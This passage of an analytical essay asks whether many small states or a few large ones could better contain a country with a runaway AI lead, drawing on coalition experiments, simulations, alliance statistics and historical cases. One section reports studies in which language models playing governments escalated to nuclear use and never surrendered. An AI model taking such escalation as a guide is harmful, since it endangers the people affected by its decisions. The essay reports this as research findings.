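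The 2010 version of *Brothers in Arms* reported that real people free-ride on their allies much less than the theory predicts. It also reported that expecting infighting later did not discourage joint effort, whereas the 2013 article reported that it did. Both versions found that solidarity fades once the common enemy is gone, but the effect of expected infighting on the war itself looks less certain.

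The experiment varied how a prize was divided but not the number of allies, so the figures for ten allies are only theoretical. States resisting a leader would also fight mainly to keep their independence, which they would not have to divide. Every ally could have a copy of a captured AI model, but only one could own each captured data centre. Agreeing beforehand on how to divide the data centres might therefore strengthen a large coalition more than a pair.

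### Simulated worlds

Computer simulations can run the rise and fall of states thousands of times. In their 1990 book *Exploring Realpolitik*, the political scientists Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll used a map of hexagons, each of which starts as a separate state. In each round, a state that is considering war compares its strength with its neighbours' and picks a target. The two sides may then look for allies. If the attacker still thinks its chances are good, they fight, and the outcome depends on relative strength and luck. Both sides lose some strength in the war, and the winner takes territory, which makes it stronger in the next round. The program repeats these steps until one state controls the whole map or the run reaches its time limit.

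Worlds of this kind can easily end under one ruler, because conquered states stay conquered. In a simplified version, suppose that each side's chance of winning a war is its share of the two sides' combined strength, that fighting destroys no strength, and that the winner absorbs the loser. If the fighting never stops, one state always ends up with everything. A leader with a strength of 60 has a 37.5 percent chance of defeating rivals with a total strength of 100, whether they are one power, two equal powers or ten. The calculation is 60/160 for one power, 60/110 × 110/160 for two, and 60/70 × 70/80 and so on up to 150/160 for ten.

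The number of powers makes no difference under these rules, even if the others also fight among themselves. In a more realistic simulation, any effect of number must come from something the programmer has added, such as a bigger advantage for the stronger side. If the chance of winning depends on the square of each side's strength and the leader fights the others in turn, the leader conquers everyone 26 percent of the time against one power, 49 percent against two and 89 percent against ten.

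Cusack's *The management of power in a warring state system* compared three policies in a large simulation: balancing, collective security and staying out of other states' wars. Collective security tended to do better at preserving a system of many states and at keeping individual states alive. But simulated states follow whatever policy the programmer gives them, so the result suggests that collective security would work well if governments kept their promises. Most doubts about collective security are about whether they would.

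In Lars-Erik Cederman's 1994 article *Emergent Polarity*, the number of great powers emerges from the simulation. Its world also begins with many small states on a grid. Some are predators, which attack a neighbour when their advantage at the border exceeds a set ratio, and the rest only defend themselves. The higher the ratio, the easier defence is. Cederman found that easier defence and defensive alliances could both make it more likely that one state would take over, although one would expect them to protect small states and keep several powers alive.

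Suppose every state has a strength of about 10. If an attacker needs an advantage of only 1.2 to 1, many states start conquering at about the same time, and several may grow large enough to block one another. If it needs 3 to 1, almost no state can attack until one reaches 30 through luck or faster growth. Each neighbour that state absorbs makes the next one easier to take, and no other state has grown large enough to stop it.

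A runaway AI lead could produce the second situation. Strong defences would protect ten small powers from one another, but would also prevent any of them from growing into a serious rival to the leader. However, Cederman's simulated states grow mainly by conquest, while real states can also grow by investing or pooling their resources.

Simulations can also use human players. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, ran a seven-player game of power politics over the internet, which allowed enough runs for statistical analysis. The game was designed to test claims from game theory about which divisions of strength allow every state to survive. One claim is that a state is safe only if some winning coalition would lose without it. If four states have strengths of 40, 40, 15 and 5, a coalition needs more than 50 to win. No winning coalition needs the state with 5, so the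 others can divide it among themselves.

By the same reasoning, a coalition of ten small powers is vulnerable to defection. Seven powers of 10 outweigh a leader of 60 if the other three stay neutral. If the leader persuades those three to join it, perhaps by offering them a share of the gains, it has 90 against 70. Two powers of 50 are more vulnerable, because if either joins the leader, the other is left with 50 against 110.

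### War games with language models

Researchers have put language models in the role of governments. In a study from early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London paired three leading models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of the 21 games, and no model surrendered, however badly it was losing. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated a world of eight nations, all run by the same model in any given game. Those models also tended to escalate, and occasionally used nuclear weapons.

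These two studies don't show that two powers are more dangerous than eight, because they used different models, scenarios and rules, and neither varied the number of nations while keeping everything else the same. An inexpensive direct test would fix the leader's strength, divide the same total strength among one, two or ten other players, and repeat the crisis hundreds of times. Human war games are much harder to repeat, and the result of a single exercise may depend on who happened to play the president.

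Even a well-controlled test with language models would leave some doubt about how governments would behave. If models never give in to the stronger state, a simulation will not show bandwagoning, one of the main ways a coalition of small states could fall apart. Models with the same training may also make the same mistakes, so ten copies of one model cannot represent ten independent governments.

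### When losing means ruin

The people in these experiments had little to lose. A volunteer in Kopányi-Peuker's game earned at least €2 from it, while a state that attacks the leader might lose its cities. None of the volunteer experiments described here tested a case in which players would lose more by acting than they could gain.

Higher stakes might also make people more willing to act. Oshima describes a 1993 study in which Keith Murnighan and colleagues asked students what they would do in hypothetical games. When volunteers would get $2 and everyone else $4, 29 percent volunteered in groups of five and 53 percent in groups of ten. When the amounts were $1,000 and $2,000, 70 percent volunteered in both group sizes. But nobody received the money, and it is easier to give up $1,000 when the choice is hypothetical.

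Students in a laboratory can also learn from practice. If they all refuse in one round, they can do better in the next, whereas states that fail to stop a runaway leader may not get another chance. Governments have intelligence services and months to negotiate, which the students lacked, but they also have ministers who disagree and voters who may not believe the threat is real.

Time matters most. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which three people had two minutes to make an investment that would benefit all of them, and the round ended as soon as one of them invested. About 84 percent of groups succeeded, but in roughly two thirds of those the investment came only in the last moments. Waiting did not reduce the investment's value in the experiment, but states facing a runaway leader are worse off for every month they wait, and they don't know how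 much time they have left.

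## Statistical studies of alliances, wars and great powers

Governments that joined or stayed out of past coalitions risked their territory and sometimes their survival, stakes that no laboratory game can reproduce. Records of European alliances and wars go back more than five centuries, so researchers can count how often the great powers united against the strongest of them. But researchers cannot randomly assign states to large and small groups, and the number of great powers changed along with weapons, trade and borders, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

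### Coalitions against the strongest land power

The study closest to the question is *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe* by Jack Levy and William Thompson (2005), which covers 1495 to 1999. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, Levy and Thompson (2007) summarised their finding that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, reports that the great powers reacted once the leading state had about a third of the system's military resources.

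A state could therefore be the strongest in Europe for a long time without facing a coalition. Fiammenghi used this result to describe how a state's safety changes as it grows. A weak state gains from extra strength because it can deter rivals and attract allies. At around one third of the system's military resources, its allies start to fear being controlled by it more than they fear their enemies, and neutral states realise that they may have to submit if it wins. Some allies leave, neutrals join the other side, and the growing state becomes less safe. If it keeps growing, it eventually becomes too strong for any coalition to beat, and the others side with it. In principle this happens at half of the system's military resources, but Fiammenghi puts it at about 45 percent because a coalition loses some of its strength in keeping its members together.

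Other states are both willing and able to contain the leader while it holds between one third and 45 percent of the total strength. If the other states have a combined strength of 100, the leader reaches one third at a strength of 50 and 45 percent at about 82. If only the leader grows, this takes about seven years when its strength doubles every ten years, and a little over four months when it doubles every six months. The four months become almost six if the other states double their strength every two years. At an average of four months per decision, two governments need about six months to agree. A coalition against a fast-growing AI leader would therefore have to start forming well before the leader reached one third, but European states usually did not react to a leader below that share.

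Fiammenghi expects other states to react the same way whether a state gains strength by conquest or by production at home. AI would be a hard test of this claim, because a new data centre alarms neighbouring states less than an army on their border does.

The thresholds also depend on how one measures strength. The Correlates of War Project, which collects data on wars and states, has an index that combines military spending, troop numbers, population, energy use, and iron and steel production. By that index, the leading great power held between 24 and 60 percent of the great powers' combined capabilities from 1816 to 2007, with a median of 37 percent. A share of one third was therefore ordinary, and in most of those years the leader was Britain or the United States, neither of which provoked a coalition of all the other great powers. Computing power might be a better measure for AI than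 armies or steel, but nobody knows what share of it would alarm other governments.

A one-third share also means less when there are fewer great powers. It is twice the average share among six powers, but only the average among three. Fiammenghi expects the threshold to be higher when there are only two great powers, but does not estimate it. The European record suggests that several great powers tend to react late, but it can't show whether two would have reacted sooner.

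Five centuries of data contain far fewer independent cases than the number of years suggests, because the state that leads in one year usually leads in the next and has mostly the same enemies. Spain under Philip II, France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany in the two world wars account for most of the well-known attempts to dominate Europe. Levy and Thompson limit their claim to Europe and perhaps some other continental systems, and states elsewhere have sometimes failed to unite against the leading state.

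### Who joins, and who has other enemies

Counting the states on each side can be misleading. Fiammenghi points out that many states sided with France during the Napoleonic Wars, but that second-tier states such as Denmark and Saxony had little effect on French security, whereas Austria, Britain and Russia could threaten it. Fiammenghi argues that what most states do doesn't matter as long as others are willing to carry a larger burden. The example is some evidence that a few large powers are better at containment, but it doesn't hold total strength constant. Denmark and Saxony mattered little because they were weak, and a dozen such states acting together might have mattered a good deal.

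Small and middling states may also have problems more urgent than the leader. *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems* (Frendem, 2016), an Oxford thesis on the European great powers from 1683 to 1913, argues that earlier theories overlooked this. A great power has to worry both about a state that might dominate everyone and about neighbours that might take a province or part of its sphere of influence. Opposing the leader uses up forces it may need against a neighbour, and the neighbour might ally with the leader. Siding with the leader protects it from the neighbour but makes domination more likely. Frendem concludes that states compare the two risks, and that siding with the strongest can be rational.

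Britain faced this choice in the 1930s. Germany threatened to dominate Europe, Italy threatened the route through Suez, and Japan threatened British possessions in Asia. Any division sent to one place was unavailable in the others. Frendem notes that Britain tried to meet all three threats at once and suffered serious defeats almost everywhere, although it avoided leaving Germany unopposed in Europe or the empire defenceless.

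Frendem reports that the theory predicts the behaviour of individual states very accurately. The tests cover only one continent before nuclear weapons, and do not treat the United States, Japan or the Ottoman Empire as full participants. But the basic point probably applies more widely. India might hesitate to join a coalition against an AI leader if Pakistan could then turn to the leader for help. A single large rival may also have hostile neighbours, but if they are all much weaker, the leader is clearly its main problem.

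### The leading sea power

*Balancing on Land and at Sea*, a later study by Levy and Thompson (2010), looked at the strongest naval power in the world over the same five centuries and found nearly the reverse. The more sea power was concentrated in one state, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

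Their explanation, which *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) reproduces at length, starts from what armies and navies can do. A large army can invade a country, occupy territory, depose the government and impose a new political system. A navy can do little of this to another great power, and sea powers have usually kept small armies and wanted markets more than land. The leading sea power has also tended to be the leading economy, so other states gain from trading with it and from the rules and protection it provides for commerce. A continental state may resent the sea power's terms of trade, but much less than it would resent an invasion. It may also want the sea power's help against a stronger neighbour.

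Fiammenghi objects to Levy and Thompson's choice of cases. They count Portugal and the Netherlands among the leading powers because of their fleets, but neither came close to dominating the other great powers, so it is unsurprising that no grand coalition formed against them. Without those two, the evidence rests mainly on Britain and the United States. One exception to the pattern is the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Netherlands all fought Britain. Frendem thinks this coalition put Britain's existence in question. Levy and Thompson claim only that such coalitions are rarer against sea powers, and they attribute the ones that do form to what the sea power does, not to its strength alone.

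David Blagden raised three further problems in an exchange with Levy and Thompson in the journal *International Security*:

- Geography: Britain and the United States are separated from other great powers by water. Their location may have reassured others more than the fact that their strength lay in ships.
- Arms build-ups: a state can respond to a sea power by building up its own forces. A count of alliances misses this.
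- Coastal denial: a state can keep a fleet away from its shores with mines, submarines and coastal guns, which cost far less than a fleet of its own. It may then have no need of allies.

Levy and Thompson can partly answer the objection about geography. Their argument is about the difference between controlling territory and dominating markets, and water is one reason a state specialises in markets. But this makes it hard to say what would happen if a state had a sea power's economy and could also coerce people on land from a distance. The other two objections are more about what the result means than whether it is true. If states were quietly arming against Britain or could defend their coasts cheaply, the absence of a coalition does not show that they felt safe or that nobody was containing the leader.

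An alliance count would miss the efforts of a large state that expands its own research to keep up with an AI leader, whereas small states that have not formed a coalition may have no defence at all.

### Whether an AI leader would look like a land power or a sea power

None of the leading states in these studies led in AI, so any comparison is an inference from Levy and Thompson's reasoning. A state that led in AI would probably resemble a sea power at first. It would sell access to its models, and its customers would get better medicines, software and scientific advice without giving up territory. Levy and Thompson argue that leading sea powers extended their control of the seas to air and space in the twentieth century. Control of the most capable AI could be the next step, and other governments might compete for close ties with the leader as they once competed for trade with Britain.

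Small states would have the strongest reason to do so, because they would be least able to build comparable AI themselves. A large state with its own AI industry would lose less by refusing the leader's products and would compete with the leader for customers. Levy and Thompson also argue that maritime powers threaten one another more than they threaten the leading land powers. By analogy, the second-largest AI power would oppose the leader earliest, and the many states that only buy AI would be slow to join that opposition.

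A state with runaway AI might not resemble a sea power for long. Levy and Thompson think states provoke coalitions when they can seize resources, remove governments and impose a political order. The AI state might eventually do some of this with cyberattacks and large numbers of drones, without first assembling an army on anyone's border. If so, other states would have treated it as a trading partner during the months when they could still have contained it.

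Which state takes the lead might also matter. *By Land or by Sea* (2025), an essay by the historian S. C. M. Paine, describes China and Russia as continental powers that want to divide the world into large spheres of influence, and contrasts this outlook with a maritime one. China has land borders with India and Russia, and only a narrow sea separates it from Japan. The United States is farther from most of the states it might threaten. If the European pattern holds, a coalition would form sooner against China than against the United States, even if the two had identical AI.

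Distance is not always reassuring, however. *The Influence of Seapower on Politics* (Gartzke and Lindsay 2020) argues that naval forces have political effects of their own, partly because ships are mobile and submarines are hard to detect. This makes it unclear where a sea power will act and what it intends. AI is ambiguous in a similar way, because a model that can repair software can also help attack it.

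### Concentrated power, alliance blocs and war

In Waltz's debate with Deutsch and Singer, both sides used "bipolar" to mean two different things. Wayman separated them in *Bipolarity and War* (1984). Power is bipolar when two states are much stronger than the rest, and alliances are bipolar when nearly all states belong to one of two hostile blocs. The Second World War had two blocs but several great powers that depended on one another. By the early 1970s, the two superpowers still dominated Europe militarily, but the blocs around them had loosened.

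Wayman tested the distinction between concentrated power and tight alliances by measuring both among the great powers about every five years from 1815 to 1965. The number of great powers varied between four and eight. Wayman measured the concentration of power by the share of the great powers' capabilities that the top two held, and the tightness of alliances by how far mutual defence pacts had reduced the number of separate groups. The two measures were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

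Wayman measured the size of a war in nation-months, so that one state at war for one month counts as one.

| | Two strongest held more than half of great-power capabilities | Capabilities more widely spread |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the period | 66% | 34% |
| Share of wars between states involving great powers | 73% | 27% |
| Typical size of these wars | Three quarters were small | Three quarters were large |

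When power was more widely spread, wars were slightly less frequent, though the difference was not statistically significant, and they were usually much larger. Wayman explains their size with Waltz's point about reckless allies, using Germany's support for Austria-Hungary in 1914 as the main example.

In a study of war, more nation-months of fighting count against a world of several great powers, but for containment the result is more mixed. The count rises when more states join a war. If Britain, Russia and the United States had stayed out of Germany's wars, those wars would have counted as much smaller, and Germany might have won them. The result may partly reflect that an attack on one great power drew in others, which is what a coalition against a leading state needs. It doesn't show whether they joined in time, and the two world wars strongly influence it.

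Haas had earlier concluded the opposite, that bipolar systems have fewer but longer wars. Wayman suspects that Haas classified historical systems by impression, without separating power from alliances.

Alliance blocs had a different effect from concentrated power. In the twentieth century, periods in which the blocs became looser had less war than the periods before them, with a correlation of −0.56. In the nineteenth century, however, looser alliances tended to come before wars. Wayman suggests that states expecting trouble may have left their blocs to keep their options open, but had no data on hostility to test this. Fear of war can also create blocs, so the twentieth-century correlation doesn't prove that blocs cause wars.

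Measures of alliance patterns are also highly inconsistent. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita counted groups among all states and found more war when there were more groups. Wayman objects that this method gave a group of Finland and Mongolia the same weight as NATO. Each correlation in Wayman's own study accounts for less than half of the variation in war.

If the twentieth-century pattern is real, it puts many small powers at a disadvantage. They can contain a strong leader only by forming something close to a single bloc, the arrangement associated with more war. One large rival could oppose the leader while other states kept ties to both, and some of those states could mediate in a crisis. This resembles Wayman's formula for peace, which combines two dominant powers with loose alliances.

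Later statistical work on 1816 to 2007 adds cooperation among the great powers. It found that concentrated power and cooperation reinforced each other, and concluded that a more peaceful world needs both. The work measures cooperation with a scale by the political scientist Konstantinos Travlos. A year gains one point if most great powers consult each other through congresses or security organisations, and another if most belong to an alliance that is not aimed at any great power. It loses one and a half points if some great powers have allied against another. For years after 1945, the scale uses alliances between states that share a great-power rival. Scores are highest for 1816 to 1822, just after Napoleon's defeat, and lowest for 1950 to 1970, the main Cold War years.

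A coalition against a leading state would lower the score, because it is an alliance aimed at another great power. Yet from 1950 to 1970, neither superpower gained control over the other or the other's main allies. In the statistics, great powers fight less when they manage the world together and one or a few of them are well ahead, but this does not establish what happens when the leading power stops cooperating, which is when the others need to contain it.

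### Coalition size, victory and sanctions

Statistics on who wins wars should be more direct evidence on whether many allies do better than a few. Frendem, drawing on earlier studies of war outcomes, says that more capabilities always raise the chance of winning a major war, and that they help most when the two sides are about equal. An ally with a strength of 10 would therefore help a coalition of 60 against a leader of 65 more than it would help a coalition of 150 against the same leader. Benjamin Graham, Erik Gartzke and Christopher Fariss argued in *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (2017) that democracies win most of their wars largely because they fight alongside more and stronger partners.

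That supports having allies, but it doesn't settle how many states should share a given amount of strength. Each additional ally normally brings its own soldiers and money, so the number of members and their total strength rise together. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare wars in which coalitions of equal strength but different numbers of members fought similar enemies under similar conditions. Modern history has only a few large coalition wars, so close matches are rare. The existing results on victory therefore can't be used to rank two powers of strength 50 against ten of strength 10.

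Lists of wars also leave out the most successful coalitions, those that deterred an attack. Frendem argues that a great power starts a major war only if it expects its side to be strong enough to win, and that most outsiders who join prefer to help the defender. If a potential attacker believes that a large coalition will hold together, it may never attack, and no war enters the data. The coalitions that do appear in the data include many that their enemies doubted would hold together.

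Research on economic sanctions draws on more cases, but its results conflict. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined sanctions since the First World War and found that wider international cooperation did not make success more likely. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan (2009) used a newer, larger set of cases and found that sanctions by several states succeeded more often than sanctions by one.

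One reason such findings conflict is that governments tend to look for partners when the task is difficult. Suppose a state acting alone succeeds in 40 percent of easy cases and 10 percent of hard ones, and that partners raise both figures by ten points. If 80 percent of the cases it takes on alone are easy, it succeeds 34 percent of the time. If only 20 percent of the joint cases are easy, the group succeeds 26 percent of the time. A simple comparison would make partners look harmful, even though they raise the chance of success in both easy and hard cases.

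How well sanctions are enforced may explain their success better than how many states impose them. Daniel Drezner argued in 2000 that joint sanctions often fail because members are tempted back into trade, and that support from an international organisation helps keep them in line. Bapat and Morgan also found that it mattered whether an institution was involved. Frendem adds that sanctions are easy to evade when there are many actors, because the target can usually find another trading partner. Ten small powers with a shared inspectorate for AI chips might therefore do better than two large ones that police only themselves, but without the inspectorate they would probably do worse.

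Most sanctions studies count a case as a success when the target gives in to a demand. A ban on AI chips could succeed without any concession if it slowed the leader for long enough, and it could fail despite a concession if the leader kept its AI programme running.

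## Historical cases of states that tried to dominate the rest

Most statistics on coalitions come from Europe, where every state that tried to dominate the continent eventually failed. Elsewhere such attempts often succeeded. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) compared eight state systems over more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance.

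*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) is a book-length study whose cases include the Assyrian Empire, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, and ancient India and China. The book classifies a system as mainly hierarchical when one state controls most of it politically and militarily. Rome qualifies, although the Parthian Empire and the larger German tribes stayed outside its control. By this standard, a state with an AI lead could dominate most of the world without a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.

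### Why balancing fails

Some of the proposed explanations resemble the volunteer's dilemma, in that distant states leave the leader's neighbours to resist it, and neighbours that cannot win alone may submit if the terms are mild. States can also be wrong about which rival to fear. If several are ambitious, defeating the strongest may allow the next strongest to dominate.

Copying the leader can also be difficult. Other states may know which reforms made it strong, but those reforms often take power or income from people who can block them.

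Conquest can also make further conquest easier if the leading state has enough capable administrators to tax and conscript the people it conquers. Otherwise, new provinces cost more to hold than they bring in. AI might loosen this limit, since much of governing a province is keeping records, translating and watching for trouble.

Kaufman and colleagues think coalitions of city-states or tribes are likely to break up when they face an empire larger than any single member, so stopping a growing empire depends on having another of similar size. This would favour a few large powers, but they offer it as a hypothesis to test. One of their co-authors, Daniel Deudney, argues that small republics could make up for their size by forming stable confederations.

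Conquered peoples with strong local loyalties tended to rebel against states seeking domination, and expanding empires met new opponents at their edges. Europe's balance of power lasted partly because Russia and later the United States joined it from outside. A state leading in AI would face no such newcomers, because today's state system already covers the world.

In 2009, the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni disputed both the study's version of balance-of-power theory and its interpretation of the evidence, and Wohlforth and colleagues replied the same year. Nexon thinks a weaker version of the theory might survive.

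How well balancing has worked also depends on whether one counts attempts or final outcomes. In ancient China, five states made six failed attempts at domination before Qin succeeded and ended the system of rival states. For containing a state that leads in AI, that one success may matter more than the six failures.

### Qin against six rivals

Seven states competed for dominance in China in the fourth century BCE, where there had once been many more. Eno (2010), in *The Warring States Period (453-221)*, describes how armies grew from ten or twenty thousand men to hundreds of thousands, which smaller states could not match. The large states annexed their small neighbours one after another. This removed the buffers between the large states and made direct wars more likely.

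Qin, in the far west, did not look like the most dangerous of the seven states. It had lost important territory to Wei between 419 and 385 BCE. *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui 2004) traces Qin's rise to reforms that began in 356 BCE. Qin gave land to all registered men and taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence. It introduced universal conscription, promoted officials on merit and built an administration that reached individual households.

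Wei had tried much of this earlier, and had invited talented men from any state to serve at its court. Shang Yang, the minister behind Qin's reforms, had worked in Wei before moving to Qin. Imitation and the movement of skilled people, which are usually reasons to expect an AI lead to shrink, helped Qin, a backward state, catch up with the states it had copied and then conquer them.

Qin started 7 percent of the wars involving great powers in the three centuries before the reforms and 54 percent afterwards. The other six states (Chu, Han, Qi, Wei, Yan and Zhao) were together stronger than Qin for about a century, and the idea of an alliance against it appeared within about thirty years of the reforms. Yet Qin's 51 wars of expansion met only eight allied responses. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances. The other three defeated Qin, but not badly enough to stop its rise.

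Joint resistance seems to have worked fairly well when it happened. The alliances beat Qin three times out of eight, while Qin won all but six of the 56 great-power wars that it started or was the target of. This comparison may overstate how well the alliances worked, because states were probably more willing to join when Qin looked vulnerable.

Qin's six rivals also fought one another for territory in more than a quarter of the period's great-power wars. For decades Qi looked more dangerous than Qin, until an alliance crushed it in 284 BCE. Qin was then clearly the main threat, but most of its rivals were already weak. Zhao could still resist, but it made peace with Qin in 279 BCE, which left Qin free to seize the western half of Chu. Qin attacked Zhao seventeen years after the peace.

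Qin worked hard to keep its opponents apart. In 312 BCE Chu and Qi, the two strongest states, were allies. Qin offered Chu 600 li of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) to leave the alliance. Chu agreed, but Qin handed over only six. Chu's king attacked Qin in anger and lost badly, and Qi did not help him. In 247 BCE an alliance under a single commander drove Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the commander, a Wei general, wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. These stories may have been embellished, since the main surviving histories date from generations later.

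Qin might have succeeded even against fewer opponents. It used one false promise to split Chu and Qi, an alliance of only two states. A single large opponent would have had no allies to lose, but Qin also exploited divisions within states. It crushed Zhao in 260 BCE after bribing high officials to have Zhao's best general removed.

By 257 BCE Qin held about half the territory in the system, and the other six states combined could no longer match it. Hui thinks the outcome remained open until the last successful alliance collapsed in 247 BCE. Qin then conquered its rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BCE, bribing officials to prevent a last-minute coalition.

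Hui rejects geography as a simple explanation for why Qin conquered its rivals while no European state did, because mountains and large rivers separated China's states too. *Balancing in Ancient China* finds that states in both China and Europe tried to balance, and attributes the different outcomes mainly to Qin's strategies. The six states Qin conquered had about a century to respond, and more time would not obviously have helped them.

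### France and the coalitions

France came close to dominating Europe between 1792 and 1815 but failed. In 1800 it had about 28 million people, while Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia together had about 90 million. All four fought France in the 1790s, but they did not all fight it at once until 1813.

The early coalitions broke up for different reasons. Prussia left the first in 1795, partly because it was more interested in dividing Poland. Spain made peace the same year and soon changed sides. Russia withdrew from the second coalition after quarrelling with Austria. In 1805 Prussia stayed neutral while Napoleon defeated the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz. When Prussia fought the next year, Napoleon destroyed most of its army before the Russians could help. He then beat Russia and made its emperor an ally. France defeated its opponents more or less one at a time, the situation in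 which divided forces are weakest under Lanchester's law.

Paul Schroeder, and later Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo, argued that most European states did not balance against Napoleon until after his disaster in Russia in 1812. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, objects that they treat the Napoleonic years in isolation, when those years were part of a single struggle that began in 1792. Whiteneck also argues that states often sided with France because it had threatened or defeated them. A coerced ally still supplies soldiers, but it is likely to leave when it safely can. Prussia changed sides early in 1813, and Austria followed that summer.

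Britain repeatedly helped rebuild the opposition. By Whiteneck's count it led five coalitions, and the sea protected it from the invasions that defeated its partners. Between 1793 and 1815 it paid its allies about £66 million, with the largest payments near the end. Subsidies reduce the problem that Olson and Zeckhauser described, because an ally no longer bears the whole cost of the army it provides. But money alone could not hold a coalition together. Prussia accepted a British subsidy in 1794, did little fighting for it and left the war the following year.

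By 1813 Napoleon had lost most of an army of about 600,000 in Russia, and Prussia and Austria had rebuilt their forces, partly by copying French methods. The allies agreed to avoid fighting Napoleon himself and to attack his subordinates until they could bring their own armies together. In October they defeated him at Leipzig with more than 300,000 men against about 200,000. The following March, in the Treaty of Chaumont, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia promised not to make peace separately. Each was to keep 150,000 men in the field, and Britain would provide another £5 million that year.

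Some scholars think Napoleon fell because he expanded too far, not because other states balanced against him. Hui considers neither explanation sufficient and stresses Napoleon's dependence on allies, who supplied half the troops for his invasion of Russia. Qin had sent an army as large as Napoleon's whole invasion force against Chu using only its own population. An ally that changes sides weakens the state it leaves and strengthens that state's opponents.

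Hui also thinks the French Revolution made France an obvious threat early on, whereas Qin's reforms looked ordinary for decades. A state that leads in AI might resemble Qin in both respects. It could replace foreign workers and soldiers with machines, and it might look like a successful software exporter until quite late.

### The East India Company

The East India Company, a British trading company, was at first much weaker than the states around it in India. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, which then ruled most of the subcontinent. It lost and had to ask for pardon and pay a fine before the emperor let it resume trading. By the 1750s the empire had broken into rival states, and the Company began a series of wars that made it the dominant power in India by 1818.

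At Plassey in 1757, the East India Company had about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Much of the larger army never fought, because its commander Mir Jafar had conspired with the Company to take the throne. Bengal's leading bankers supported the plot. In 1764 the Company beat the combined forces of the Mughal emperor, the neighbouring state of Awadh and Mir Qasim, a later ruler of Bengal whom it had driven out. The emperor then granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. With this income it built an army of more than 150,000 men, most of them Indian, by the early nineteenth century.

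The Company's main remaining rivals were Mysore, Hyderabad and the Marathas, a confederacy of rulers in western and central India. Together they were stronger than the Company, and around 1780 they formed an alliance against it. The Company persuaded Hyderabad to withdraw and made peace with the Marathas in 1782, while Mysore fought on. In the next war, from 1790 to 1792, Hyderabad and the Marathas fought on the Company's side, and Mysore lost half its territory. The Company ended Mysore's independence in 1799. In 1803 it attacked the Marathas, and Holkar, one of their most powerful rulers, stayed out until the Company had beaten two of the others.

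Each of these choices made some sense at the time. Hyderabad had fought the Marathas for decades, so it had good reason to want protection from them. The Company provided protection in return for money and control of the state's foreign policy. A ruler could gain safety from a neighbour but lost the means to resist the Company later.

Better weapons explain only part of the East India Company's success. Indian rulers made or bought good artillery and hired European officers to train their infantry. Maratha forces lost the Battle of Assaye in 1803 but killed or wounded more than 1,500 of the Company's soldiers. The Company had more reliable revenue and credit than most of its rivals, and Britain could send it reinforcements by sea. Similarly, a state that catches up with an AI leader's technology could remain weaker if the leader is richer and better organised.

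The Company depended heavily on Indian soldiers, bankers and allied rulers. The Disorder of Things' *Modernity is everything empires are everywhere* (2015) describes European power in Sri Lanka and on the West African coast as depending on similarly uncertain local relationships into the early nineteenth century. An AI leader that needs foreign chips, data centres or customers would have the same weakness. But one small state that stopped cooperating would lose the benefits of cooperation and make little difference by itself.

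Of these cases, the wars that began in 1686 and 1757 come closest to a comparison between one large opponent and several smaller ones, and the single empire did better. However, the Company was also much weaker in 1686, and the collapse of Mughal rule probably reduced India's total military strength as well as dividing it.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It also had by far the largest economy. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted it to threaten war while the monopoly lasted, to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons. The American government never issued such an ultimatum.

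One reason was that the United States' lead was less useful than it seemed. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, with few aircraft able to deliver them. In May 1949 the Harmon report, a secret military study, assessed a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its army's ability to advance into Western Europe.

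When only the United States had the atomic bomb, the Soviet army could still threaten America's allies in return. The American monopoly also failed to prevent the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, which began in June 1948. The Americans and British responded by supplying the city from the air.

American politics also restrained the government. Soldiers and their families wanted to return to civilian life quickly after the war, and many officials thought a surprise attack would be immoral. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy through the United Nations. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the new system was working. A less restrained government might have pressed its advantage harder, especially if it had expected the advantage to keep growing.

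The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than most American experts had expected. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had passed detailed designs to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet program a year or two. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which it did with a vast workforce that included prisoners.

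Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. These dates suggest that a large rival can copy a difficult technology faster than middle powers can, even when it is poorer than the leader. The Soviet economy was perhaps a third the size of the American one. But political priorities also affected the timing, and British scientists had an advantage from working on the wartime project.

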